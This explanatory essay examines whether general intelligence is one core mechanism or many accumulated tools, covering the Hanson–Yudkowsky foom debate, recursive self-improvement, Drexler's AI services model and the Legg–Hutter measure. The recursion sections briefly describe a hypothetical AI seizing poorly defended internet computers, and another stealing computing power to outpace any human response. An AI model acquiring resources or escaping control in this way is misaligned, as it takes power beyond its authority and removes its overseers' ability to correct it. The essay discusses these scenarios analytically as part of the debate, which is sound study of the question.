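# Is general intelligence one core mechanism or many accumulated tools?

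## What are the two views of general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of subjects, including ones that are new to the learner. Humans have a good deal of it. Natural selection shaped them to forage, raise children and get along in small groups, but they can also do accounting, surgery and astronomy. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted machines with the same breadth since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how such a machine would have to work.

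On the core view, general intelligence depends on one mechanism, or a few, that serve nearly all domains. On the toolbox view, it consists of many partly specialised abilities and a large body of knowledge, acquired piece by piece.

On the core view, general intelligence is mainly one way of learning that works across many subjects. A woman with this ability could take up plumbing, then bookkeeping, then boat repair, starting with no knowledge of pipes or ledgers, and be good at each within a year or so. Understanding how she learns would explain most of what is remarkable about her. On the toolbox view, general intelligence is a collection of many specific skills and pieces of knowledge. It is like a garage that can fix almost any car because it has four hundred tools, a shelf of manuals and a mechanic who remembers which models have bolts that snap. No single tool is responsible for the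 garage's range, and each new one lets the mechanic take on a few more jobs.

Neither view is complete, because even a mind with a strong core mechanism accumulates many specific tools and needs some way to choose among them. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a capable mind has some general machinery and a lot of particular knowledge. They disagree about how much of the performance comes from the general machinery, and about what would happen if someone found a much better version of it.

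The disagreement was sharpest between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who holds the toolbox view, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who holds the core view. They argued on a shared blog in 2008 and debated live in 2011. After the live debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture means the general design of a thinking system, and content means the specific knowledge, skills and methods it holds. In the garage, the manuals and wrenches are content, and the way the mechanic goes from a strange noise to the right wrench is architecture. Some of the dispute arises because the distinction is not always clear. For example, a habit of checking one's own reasoning could count as either.

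Hanson later replaced "chunky" with "lumpy". Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones, and his favourite measure of it is academic citations. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, he said that in every field, including mathematics, the most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations. Citations are a rough measure because they reflect how much attention researchers give a paper, not what its idea made possible. Hanson allows that fields might differ in some deeper sense.

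A discontinuity is a sudden advance on a metric, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best locomotives had gained one mile per hour each year and a new engine then added fifteen at once, that would be a fifteen-year discontinuity. A discontinuity is a single event, whereas lumpiness is a property of a whole history. Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another, as when knowing Latin makes Italian easier to learn. People who hold the core view should expect a lot of transfer, even between distant subjects, while those who hold the toolbox view should expect it to fade quickly as the subjects become less alike.

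### Four claims that people run together

The claim that general intelligence is one thing can mean at least four different things, and people often use evidence for one of them to argue for another.

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles and arithmetic. Psychologists summarise this pattern in test scores with a single variable, the general factor, or g. Hanson accepts the pattern but denies that it shows a special piece of brain design. In his 2011 post he offered other explanations, including assortative mating. If people who are good at different things tend to marry each other, their children can inherit both strengths, and the abilities will be correlated even without a shared mechanism.

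The mechanistic claim is that a mind uses one process to perform tasks in many domains. This could be true even if people's scores on different tasks were uncorrelated. If everybody had exactly the same all-purpose reasoning process, differences in performance would come only from what each person had studied, and a good plumber would be no more likely than anyone else to be a good bookkeeper.

The description claim is that the essential design of general intelligence is short. This is usually measured by description length, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or behaviour. A short design can still need a great deal of content to be useful. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the literature on how to play well is vast. K. Eric Drexler (2019) applied this point to learning in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that an ideal, fully general learning algorithm would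 "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because a real learner has limited time, information and resources.

The innovation claim is that gains arrive in a few large steps. But one mechanism can improve smoothly. Hanson's example in the AI Impacts interview is the locomotive. Records going back to about 1800 show a fairly smooth rise in the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, although they remained the same general kind of machine. An accumulation of tools can also produce a leap. On Hanson's account of human origins, our ancestors became modestly better than chimpanzees at watching others, mirroring what they saw, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds. Together those changes crossed a threshold past which culture could accumulate, and humans advanced rapidly.

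The table gives, for each claim, an imaginary case where that claim is true and the other three are false.

| Claim | What it amounts to | A case where only this claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Abilities rise and fall together | Hundreds of separate, intricate abilities that improve gradually, all of which suffer when nutrition is poor |
| Mechanistic | One process does the work in many domains | A sprawling all-purpose reasoner, the same in everyone, that evolution refines a little at a time; scores differ only with study |
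| Description | The essential design is short | A brief learning rule that grows a separate circuit for each task, each one only as good as the practice behind it |
| Innovation | Gains arrive in a few large steps | Three long, unrelated inventions, for vision, language and planning, that supply most of the total ability |

People are most likely to object to the description case. Someone with the core view could reply that the brief learning rule is the single mechanism, and that the circuits are only what it produces. That is a fair reading, and it shifts the dispute to whether "intelligence" means the learning or the finished skill. The woman in the new town is intelligent in the learning sense on the day she arrives, though she can't fix a boiler until months later.

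The claims are logically independent, but they are still related. Hanson told AI Impacts that a theory with 100,000 pieces isn't simple, and that one with ten pieces could be, but then each piece must be big. So anyone who thinks intelligence is simple should expect a few huge discoveries. This seems right if two further assumptions hold. The first is that each piece improves performance as soon as somebody finds it, though Hanson says in the same interview that big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work. The second is that the pieces, and not the content, supply most of the performance. If either assumption is false, a simple design is compatible with slow, even progress.

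### Who holds the toolbox view

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the toolbox view its classic form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He had begun to work out the view in the early 1970s with Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. According to the Academy of Achievement's biography of Minsky, they held that a mind needs many kinds of mechanism because different tasks call for fundamentally different ones.

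Minsky's alternative is a mind with several ways of doing everything. A person learns many methods for each kind of goal and, when one fails, tries another. If they all fail, a higher level of organisation can change the strategy. If an entire agency (his word for a group of cooperating processes) breaks down, the brain can fall back on earlier versions of it, and after that on quite different families of agencies. Some of this variety comes from evolution, which left machinery from fish, reptiles and early mammals in the human brain. Some comes from language and culture, which give each person methods that millions of ancestors developed. None of the methods has to be perfect, because the mind also remembers how each one tends to go wrong.

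One objection is that whatever notices the failure and picks the next method looks a lot like a general core. Minsky's reply is that no single process picks the method. Decisions emerge from conflict and negotiation among many processes that keep challenging one another. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he said that animals have no survival instinct, just a collection of mechanisms that solve problems in different situations, and he thought the mind was the same. *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), a paper on Minsky's book, opens with a quotation that applies this idea to research method. Because thousands of specialised subsystems do the brain's work, according to the quotation, nobody should hope to understand the brain as particle physicists understand matter, by looking for the simplest unifying idea.

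Minsky was sketching a design in these passages, and he reported no experiment that could distinguish it from a rival. His example of an amazing feat is that a person can go a lifetime without putting a fork in an eye or leaving by the window. Many overlapping methods explain that kind of reliability well, but it is less obvious that they explain how a species with a forager's brain came to do astronomy.

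Drexler, an engineer, applied the toolbox idea to a whole industry rather than a single mind. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford describes comprehensive AI services, which are systems that developers build to perform tasks such as translation or engineering design. The range of services widens over time. One of the services is developing new services, so the industry can produce systems for new kinds of task. By any test of behaviour, the industry as a whole is then generally intelligent, though no single system needs to be. Improvements in AI can still lead to further improvements, but this happens in the research process and doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself.

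Drexler also argues that AI development already separates learning from competence. A training algorithm can produce a translation system that doesn't contain the algorithm and learns nothing more once in use. People learn and perform tasks with the same brain, which makes learning and competence easy to confuse.

Drexler's report came out one month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model (a network that learns to predict text). In 2023 he revisited it in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a single general system would be no simpler than a set of services, because it would only hide the complexity. He now thought language models undercut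 this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". A critic, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, attributed the problem to the report's neglect of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The critic had come away from the report picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, but acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

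Drexler replies that developers still specialise these models with further training and prompts, and that generality makes this easier. He has a point, since he defined a service by what it does, not by what is inside it, and one model can provide many services. But the expectation that breadth would come from separately built specialists was wrong. A network that both translates and writes code shows that a single system can cover many domains. It may still contain thousands of separate tricks, and it needed a vast amount of training text, so the mechanistic and description claims both remain open.

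### Who holds the core view

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter makes the purest version of the claim that the essence of general intelligence can be written down. Around 2000 he published AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal agent that, given unlimited computing power, would learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate.

Yudkowsky's claim is about minds that could exist. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that there is a "relatively simple core structure" behind every complicated thinking machine that works. Without it, he thinks, the world would contain only unrelated special-purpose solutions and nothing like general intelligence. He argues that the same sorts of regularity turn up everywhere, so one way of finding and using them will work everywhere. He also expects learners to find it, because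 wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which are corrected when they don't match what happens. He therefore expects natural selection or machine training to push very different learners towards roughly the same answer.

His evidence is that humans walked on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution selected for space travel. This kind of achievement is missing from Minsky's fork and window examples, and it is probably the best intuitive case for a core. But it doesn't settle the question, because the toolbox view can explain the Moon landing too. Hanson replies in the AI Impacts interview that an individual human without accumulated culture isn't much better than a chimpanzee. On that account, the Moon landing came from a very large stock of inherited content.

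Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for the core view more recently, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered, and he offers the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. He expects this core to be the basis of a new kind of AI that is far more powerful than today's, needs far less computing power, and arrives suddenly and in one place. This combines the description claim with the innovation claim, and Byrnes concedes a weakness in the combination, which is that technologies with huge profit potential rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include the wheeled suitcase and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea for decades, but both are small changes to simple objects, so they are weak evidence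 about whether a large and powerful idea about thinking remains undiscovered.

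## What did Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking one day, but they disagreed about whether a single machine could leave everybody else behind in the process. Yudkowsky thought one probably would. He called this "AI go FOOM", and "foom" is still the word for one AI system's very fast rise from modest to overwhelming ability. The rise would take weeks or hours and happen inside that system, not across the whole economy.

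Hanson doubted that this would happen locally, while most other skeptics doubted that it would happen so fast. He expected rapid growth too, but thought many firms, people and machines would share in it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his views, according to which the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now.

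Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of posts from June to December 2008, then in a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains the posts and a transcript of the live debate. The core view matters here because a system that pulls ahead of the rest of the world needs some advantage that others can't quickly copy. Yudkowsky's main candidate for that advantage was a better general way of thinking.

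### The company that improves its own tools

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would convince them that a firm called UberTool had even a tiny chance of carrying out its business plan. The firm makes tools for making tools. A better lathe helps people make a better drill, which helps them make the next lathe. When such loops are short and each tool greatly helps in making the next, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. These bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

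The next day Hanson offered the closest real case he knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart saw, long before most people, that good software would help his team write better software. In 1968 the team gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first look at a mouse, and also showed them hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was skilled, had a large head start on one of the century's most powerful inventions, and followed a plan much like UberTool's, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

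Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed a key insight, or that a trip through time to see modern software would have made much difference. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Somebody has to notice, for instance, that users close the window without saving their work. A brilliant team of twenty will not run into most of these problems because it doesn't have enough users.

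Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* he argued that Engelbart's tools sped up the visible part of intellectual work but left the hidden part, which the brain does, unchanged. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing went into fighting the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%, which would do very little to help anyone design the next tool. A small team also gets most of its progress from outside, in the form of chips, electricity and other people's software. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds half a percent. Yudkowsky thought this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do.

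Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, since he had no such mind. Hanson would still expect a machine researcher to depend on thousands of small discoveries made elsewhere, while Yudkowsky would expect it to make them itself.

### Recursion

Yudkowsky's own argument starts from a pattern he saw in history. Natural selection built brains, and brains then produced farming, science and machines, but no human invention redesigned the brain. The first farmers had the same brain regions we have. Writing and science changed how people think, but in his view only shallowly compared with the brain's underlying complexity. He used the term "protected level" for the part that does the improving but that nobody can improve. An AI that understood its own code well enough to rewrite it would have no protected level.

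He expressed the change as a pair of equations. When the thing doing the improving stays the same, progress y depends only on time:

y = f(t)

When progress feeds back into whatever is producing it, the rate of progress depends on how much there has already been:

dy/dt = f(y)

He illustrated this with a bond that costs $100 and pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total collected grows linearly, y = mt, and reaches $500 after fifty years. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the holdings grow exponentially, with dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt), and reach about $11,700 in the same time.

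Yudkowsky expected an AI's growth to be more like the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942, than the bond's smooth curve. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads on average to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2. If k is 0.9, the total is 10. Above 1, the total has no limit. In the Chicago reactor k was 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

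Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalls. A compiler, the program that turns human-written code into instructions for a machine, can speed up its own code, perhaps by 50%, but only once. Eurisko, an AI program that revised some of its own rules, also stopped making progress. He thought a weak AI would stall too, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. From then on he expected it to take off. He used the term "soft-takeoff keyhole" for the narrow case between stalling and takeoff, where returns diminish at exactly the rate needed for steady progress that people could keep up with.

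The equation dy/dt = y^a allows more than two outcomes. If a is greater than 1, y becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a foom. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is between 0 and 1, y grows more slowly than exponentially but never stops growing. When a is one half, for example, y grows roughly as the square of time. So steady percentage growth is a narrow target, but for a wide range of values of a, a self-improving system keeps getting better for a long time without exploding.

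Yudkowsky doubted these slower outcomes because of the historical record. He argued that natural selection had pushed on brains at a roughly constant rate, and that as far as he could see, brains had improved at a constant or rising pace, with no sign of diminishing returns. Brains that stayed the same had then produced knowledge at an exponential pace or faster. He conceded that deliberate design of minds might run into diminishing returns that blind evolution had not. He didn't believe anybody could solve such equations to describe a real AI, and he held only to the qualitative forecast.

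Hanson had objected to an early version of this argument in June 2008. He argued that if changes to the process of improvement matter so much, the great accelerations of the past should coincide with them. He identified the last three as the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and said that all three raised growth rates by similar amounts. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone farm. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. It mattered to him because it led to cities, specialists and eventually writing. Hanson then asked why a change of this type should cause a speed-up in the future if it hadn't reliably caused one in the past. In December Yudkowsky answered that the past contained no feedback of this type, and that extending old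 trends to a self-rewriting AI was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the historical record can't do much to confirm his forecast.

### Recursion without a core

This argument does not depend on the core view, although people often treat the two as one position. A programming system made of fifty thousand unrelated tricks would have no core. But if each trick helped it find an average of 1.1 new ones, k would be above 1 and the system would foom, even if every new trick were small. A system could also have a core and not foom. On the core view, people have a mechanism that serves nearly every domain, but they have never been able to edit it.

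A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Debating Yudkowsky*. If the best human researcher has H insights a week, the first better machine might have 10H or 100H, which could be a decisive lead even if each insight is small. Yudkowsky's list of possible futures includes one close to this, which he called the major nightmare scenario. In it, programmers who only partly understand what they are doing build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, and only then comes to understand intelligence.

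Hardware could also produce a jump without a core mechanism. Yudkowsky described an AI that improves itself so slowly that its next changes would take fifty years, but then seizes all the poorly defended computers on the internet. He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but that alone could push it past the critical point.

A core would make a foom easier, because a single improvement to it would help in every subject, including AI research. Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Hanson accepted that such insights exist but thought their scope probably followed something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few broad ones.

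Yudkowsky also recognized that evolution might miss a core mechanism even where one was available, because accumulated tools can remove the pressure to find it. In his parable, creatures evolve the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything they meet, and general addition no longer gives them any reproductive advantage.

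In *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold where a mind becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place. But he added that the gap might instead be "the sum of a cascade", a chain of different developments in which each makes the next possible, as farming led to surpluses and surpluses to professional specialists. If human intelligence arose that way, human evolution is poor evidence for a core mechanism. The recursion argument would lose very little, since recursion is supposed to speed up cascades too.

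Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting generality was an analogy with manufacturing. He wrote that many specialised parts of the brain produce each human skill by passing information to one another. A machine with human ability in biological research and nothing else would therefore be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. The core he described in 2008 has many parts rather than a single mechanism, and it counts as a core because every skill draws on the same parts.

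### The live debate and Hanson's chain

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, and Hanson disagreed.

Yudkowsky, who held the core view, guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes to build a mind. He was sure the number wasn't one or a thousand, but admitted that his estimate was a sense he had from reading the field and couldn't easily quantify. Later in the debate, when Hanson said that an AI in a basement would need many architectural insights to beat the world, Yudkowsky said it seemed more like one or two.

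Hanson replied by comparing minds to New York City. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but hardly anyone would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because New York's power comes from the number of people there doing specific things. He thought a mind's power likewise comes from how much specific content it holds. But residents are hard to move, whereas a new mind can read what older minds have written. How much architecture matters therefore depends partly on how easily a good design can absorb existing content.

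In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson listed what he thought a foom would require. There must be many powerful, undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking, and using them must require rebuilding a brain, so that ordinary people can't just learn them. When the field reaches a pivotal stage, one team must find such an insight and build an AI around it. This AI must then find further insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results put together, rebuilding itself each time. It must become so good at thinking in general that within a few weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined. One super-powerful insight could replace the repeated rebuilding.

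Hanson left out the advantages of silicon, including editable code, because every competing team would have them. This part of his chain fits Yudkowsky's argument least well. If k has to pass 1 before editable code is any use for self-improvement, the team that gets there a month early can use it that way a month before the others. Whether a month is enough depends on the speed of the feedback, which brings back the question about recursion.

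The table lists the six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered, as Hanson reported them, with Hanson's replies.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Human abilities share a strong common IQ factor | The correlation can have causes other than a shared piece of design |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and it is unclear that the errors do much harm in typical real choices |
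| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate culture, which pays off only past a threshold |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Neither can people with low IQs, who have no different architecture as far as anyone knows |
| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields | Science had to wait for enough people and communication |
| Researchers who aim at general AI work on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

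The invention of science looks like a clear case of a single idea that helped nearly everywhere. People learned to test their beliefs by experiment, and progress sped up in fields that had little else in common. If humans overlooked that idea for most of their history, they may be overlooking others as important. Hanson replied that a scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places and hadn't been particularly useful by itself. He guessed that it became useful through networks of specialists, which couldn't form until the economy was large and dense enough. On his account, a potter who carefully tested her clays in a town of two thousand might have been as good a scientist as anyone, but her results were lost when she died because nobody had repeated her tests or built on them.

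Neither man brought much evidence. Hanson named no earlier group that had the method and failed to benefit from it, and wrote only that people had "probably" tried similar things at too small a scale. Yudkowsky named no small, isolated group that adopted the method and raced ahead. Even if he is right about the history, science supports only part of his case. In 2008 he classed it as metaknowledge, meaning content about how to think, rather than as part of the brain's design. People with ordinary brains could learn it, and so could their rivals. It is therefore evidence that one broad idea can bring large benefits, but not that those benefits would stay with whoever found it first. He argued for the second claim by extrapolation, reasoning that if such a shallow change to thinking did so much, a change to the brain's own methods should do far more.

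Hanson then gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Economists who study innovation credit most of its value to many small improvements. Whatever first set humans apart, like farming and industry later, made the population grow faster but did not immediately increase the number of people who could be supported. Hanson concluded that the gains came from spreading innovations faster. Older AI researchers said that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, had concluded that AI lacked knowledge more than architecture. Most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods harder, or when a team integrated many small contributions.

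The argument from growth rates is the most interesting of these, but it could also support Yudkowsky's side. If faster sharing changed the world three times, an AI design that let thousands of copies share everything they learned would be a strong candidate for a fourth change. Hanson would reply that rivals would soon copy the design, as they had copied farming.

The audience vote, which is not evidence about AI, favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson called this a "win" (his quotation marks), though the second count had twenty fewer votes and both men had lost some. He added that the result probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates and he had won his previous one the same way.

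### Returns on reinvestment

Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the disagreement into a question that researchers could study. He asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in building larger, faster or better-designed minds. He described three possible worlds, depending on the size of that return, k.

If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for a linear gain. An AI that puts work w into improving itself might then gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain would bring the total to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the total rises from about 6.908 to about 6.915, using natural logarithms, and further reinvestment barely changes it.

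If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the work and growth gradually speeds up. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of clever people reinvesting what they discover, and any single AI would be small beside seven billion humans. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

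If k is far above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion", because an AI can reinvest in its own size, speed and basic methods, something humans could never do.

The speed of a foom also depends on how quickly the returns arrive. In the Chicago reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. The reaction needed those late neutrons to sustain itself, so its output doubled only every two minutes. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, new chip factories are like the late neutrons. If it can improve itself without waiting for them, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power, a foom could be over before anyone outside could respond. If most gains have to wait for factories, people would have time to respond even with k above 1.

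Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing from the reactor to AI, and that his three worlds were points on a spectrum that combined several separate questions into one number. He wanted each side to write down its curves for returns on investment and state which versions historical evidence already ruled out. He offered this as an open problem, and nobody had yet measured k for an AI. The framework doesn't favor the core view or the toolbox view, since either many small improvements or a few large ones could raise k above 1.

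### What would change their minds

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He would be particularly influenced by important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. He was willing to call AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, a lump, but he thought it was no bigger than earlier lumps in computing.

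In December 2008, Yudkowsky had made his own list of things that shouldn't happen if he was right. An AI that modified itself haphazardly shouldn't climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor should programmers be able to make smooth progress with an AI that mostly didn't modify itself, taking it to human level and then a little beyond a very smart human, without an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out a population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, with none more competent overall than one person. He took this to be Hanson's forecast, but acknowledged that he might be describing a straw version of Hanson's view. He wrote that smooth progress that stopped at about average human ability would count against him only "to some degree".

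Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in May 2022 in *Foom Update*, writing that the newest AI systems had done almost no self-reflection or self-improvement, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He conceded that architecture seemed to affect their performance substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier systems. He called all this weak evidence because he thought advanced general AI was still a long way off. His point about self-improvement is the most likely to become outdated, since it describes what developers had chosen to build by 2022.

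In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, a reviewer judged that Hanson's predictions had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson admired. But he had expected AI projects to have great trouble sharing what their systems learned, because each project had its own design. Hanson had expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and most projects did adopt neural networks, largely of one type, so developers now routinely reuse each other's trained models. The reviewer also faulted Yudkowsky for treating algorithms as so much more important than computing power. In 2008 he had suspected that a desktop computer of the day could run a mind of roughly human ability, if somebody knew how to write it. The convergence gives both sides some support in the larger dispute,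 because Hanson predicted that a design would spread between laboratories, and someone with the core view would have hoped for a single design that works for text, images and speech.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2021, when he wrote that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He remained confident that a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Before AI was capable enough to do that, he said, there might be stretches where simply adding computing power and training produced large gains, but he was much less certain how fast those would go.

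Hanson restated his case in 2023. A reader commenting on *What are reasonable AI fears*, a post that shares his essay, quoted him as saying that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long are each quite rare. The reader added that the first two look correlated, since an ability to improve oneself would tend to produce fast progress. If so, a foom is more likely than multiplying the three probabilities would suggest.

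## Does a mathematical definition of general intelligence imply a short program?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how large the missing insights into intelligence were, but never agreed on a precise definition of what those insights should produce. Precise definitions exist, and the best known fits on one line. A short program for general intelligence would support the core view, but a short definition doesn't guarantee a short program, or any program at all.

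### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter is the computer scientist behind AIXI. They wrote the definition as an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

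Here π is the agent, anything that takes in what has happened so far and picks an action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. μ is an environment, anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent gets a reward if it guesses the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward any environment can give at 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all environments that obey this cap and that a computer could simulate.

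K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones in the agent's score, Υ (upsilon).

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Anyone who answers 10 has used Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial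 Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. An agent that earns the full reward in the other two and nothing in the 2-bit one scores about 0.03, although it has mastered twice as many environments. An agent that earns 60% of the full reward in all three scores about 0.17, still less than the first agent.

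Legg and Hutter's measure covers infinitely many environments, so narrow specialists usually score badly. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it counts for little in the score, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards, picks the best-looking one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A longer memory raises that agent's score, because it can then win a game that rewards alternating between two moves. Planning two steps ahead raises the score again, because the agent will then put up with climbing a slide for the ride down. These improvements are modest and separate, which is how general ability should grow if the toolbox view is right.

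The measure depends only on what an agent does, so very different mechanisms can earn the same score. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Legg and Hutter replied that they didn't care whether an agent was clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it could solve a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that such a table can come as close as anyone likes to the highest possible score. In their version, distant rewards count for less and less, so the table only needs to copy the best agent's choices for a certain number of steps. If ten different things can happen after each action, a table covering fifty steps needs about 10^50 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. This is an extreme case of the toolbox view, with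 one stored answer for every situation and no general method, and it would still count as extremely intelligent, so a high score doesn't imply a core mechanism.

### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure, so its definition is hardly longer than the measure itself:

AIXI = the π that maximises Υ(π)

At each step AIXI discards every environment that conflicts with what has happened so far and weights the rest by their simplicity. It then calculates the expected reward of every course of action and takes the first step of the best one. In the toy case, suppose the agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only the 2-bit environment rewards pulling the left one. AIXI pulls left, because that environment has about eight times the weight of the other two together. If no reward comes, it rules that environment out and treats the 5-bit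 environment as 32 times as likely as the 10-bit one, because its description is five bits shorter.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that simulates some environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can keep improving its estimates, but it can't find out how close they are. Hutter also designed a version that does at least as well as any other agent within a time limit t and a size limit l. It needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301.

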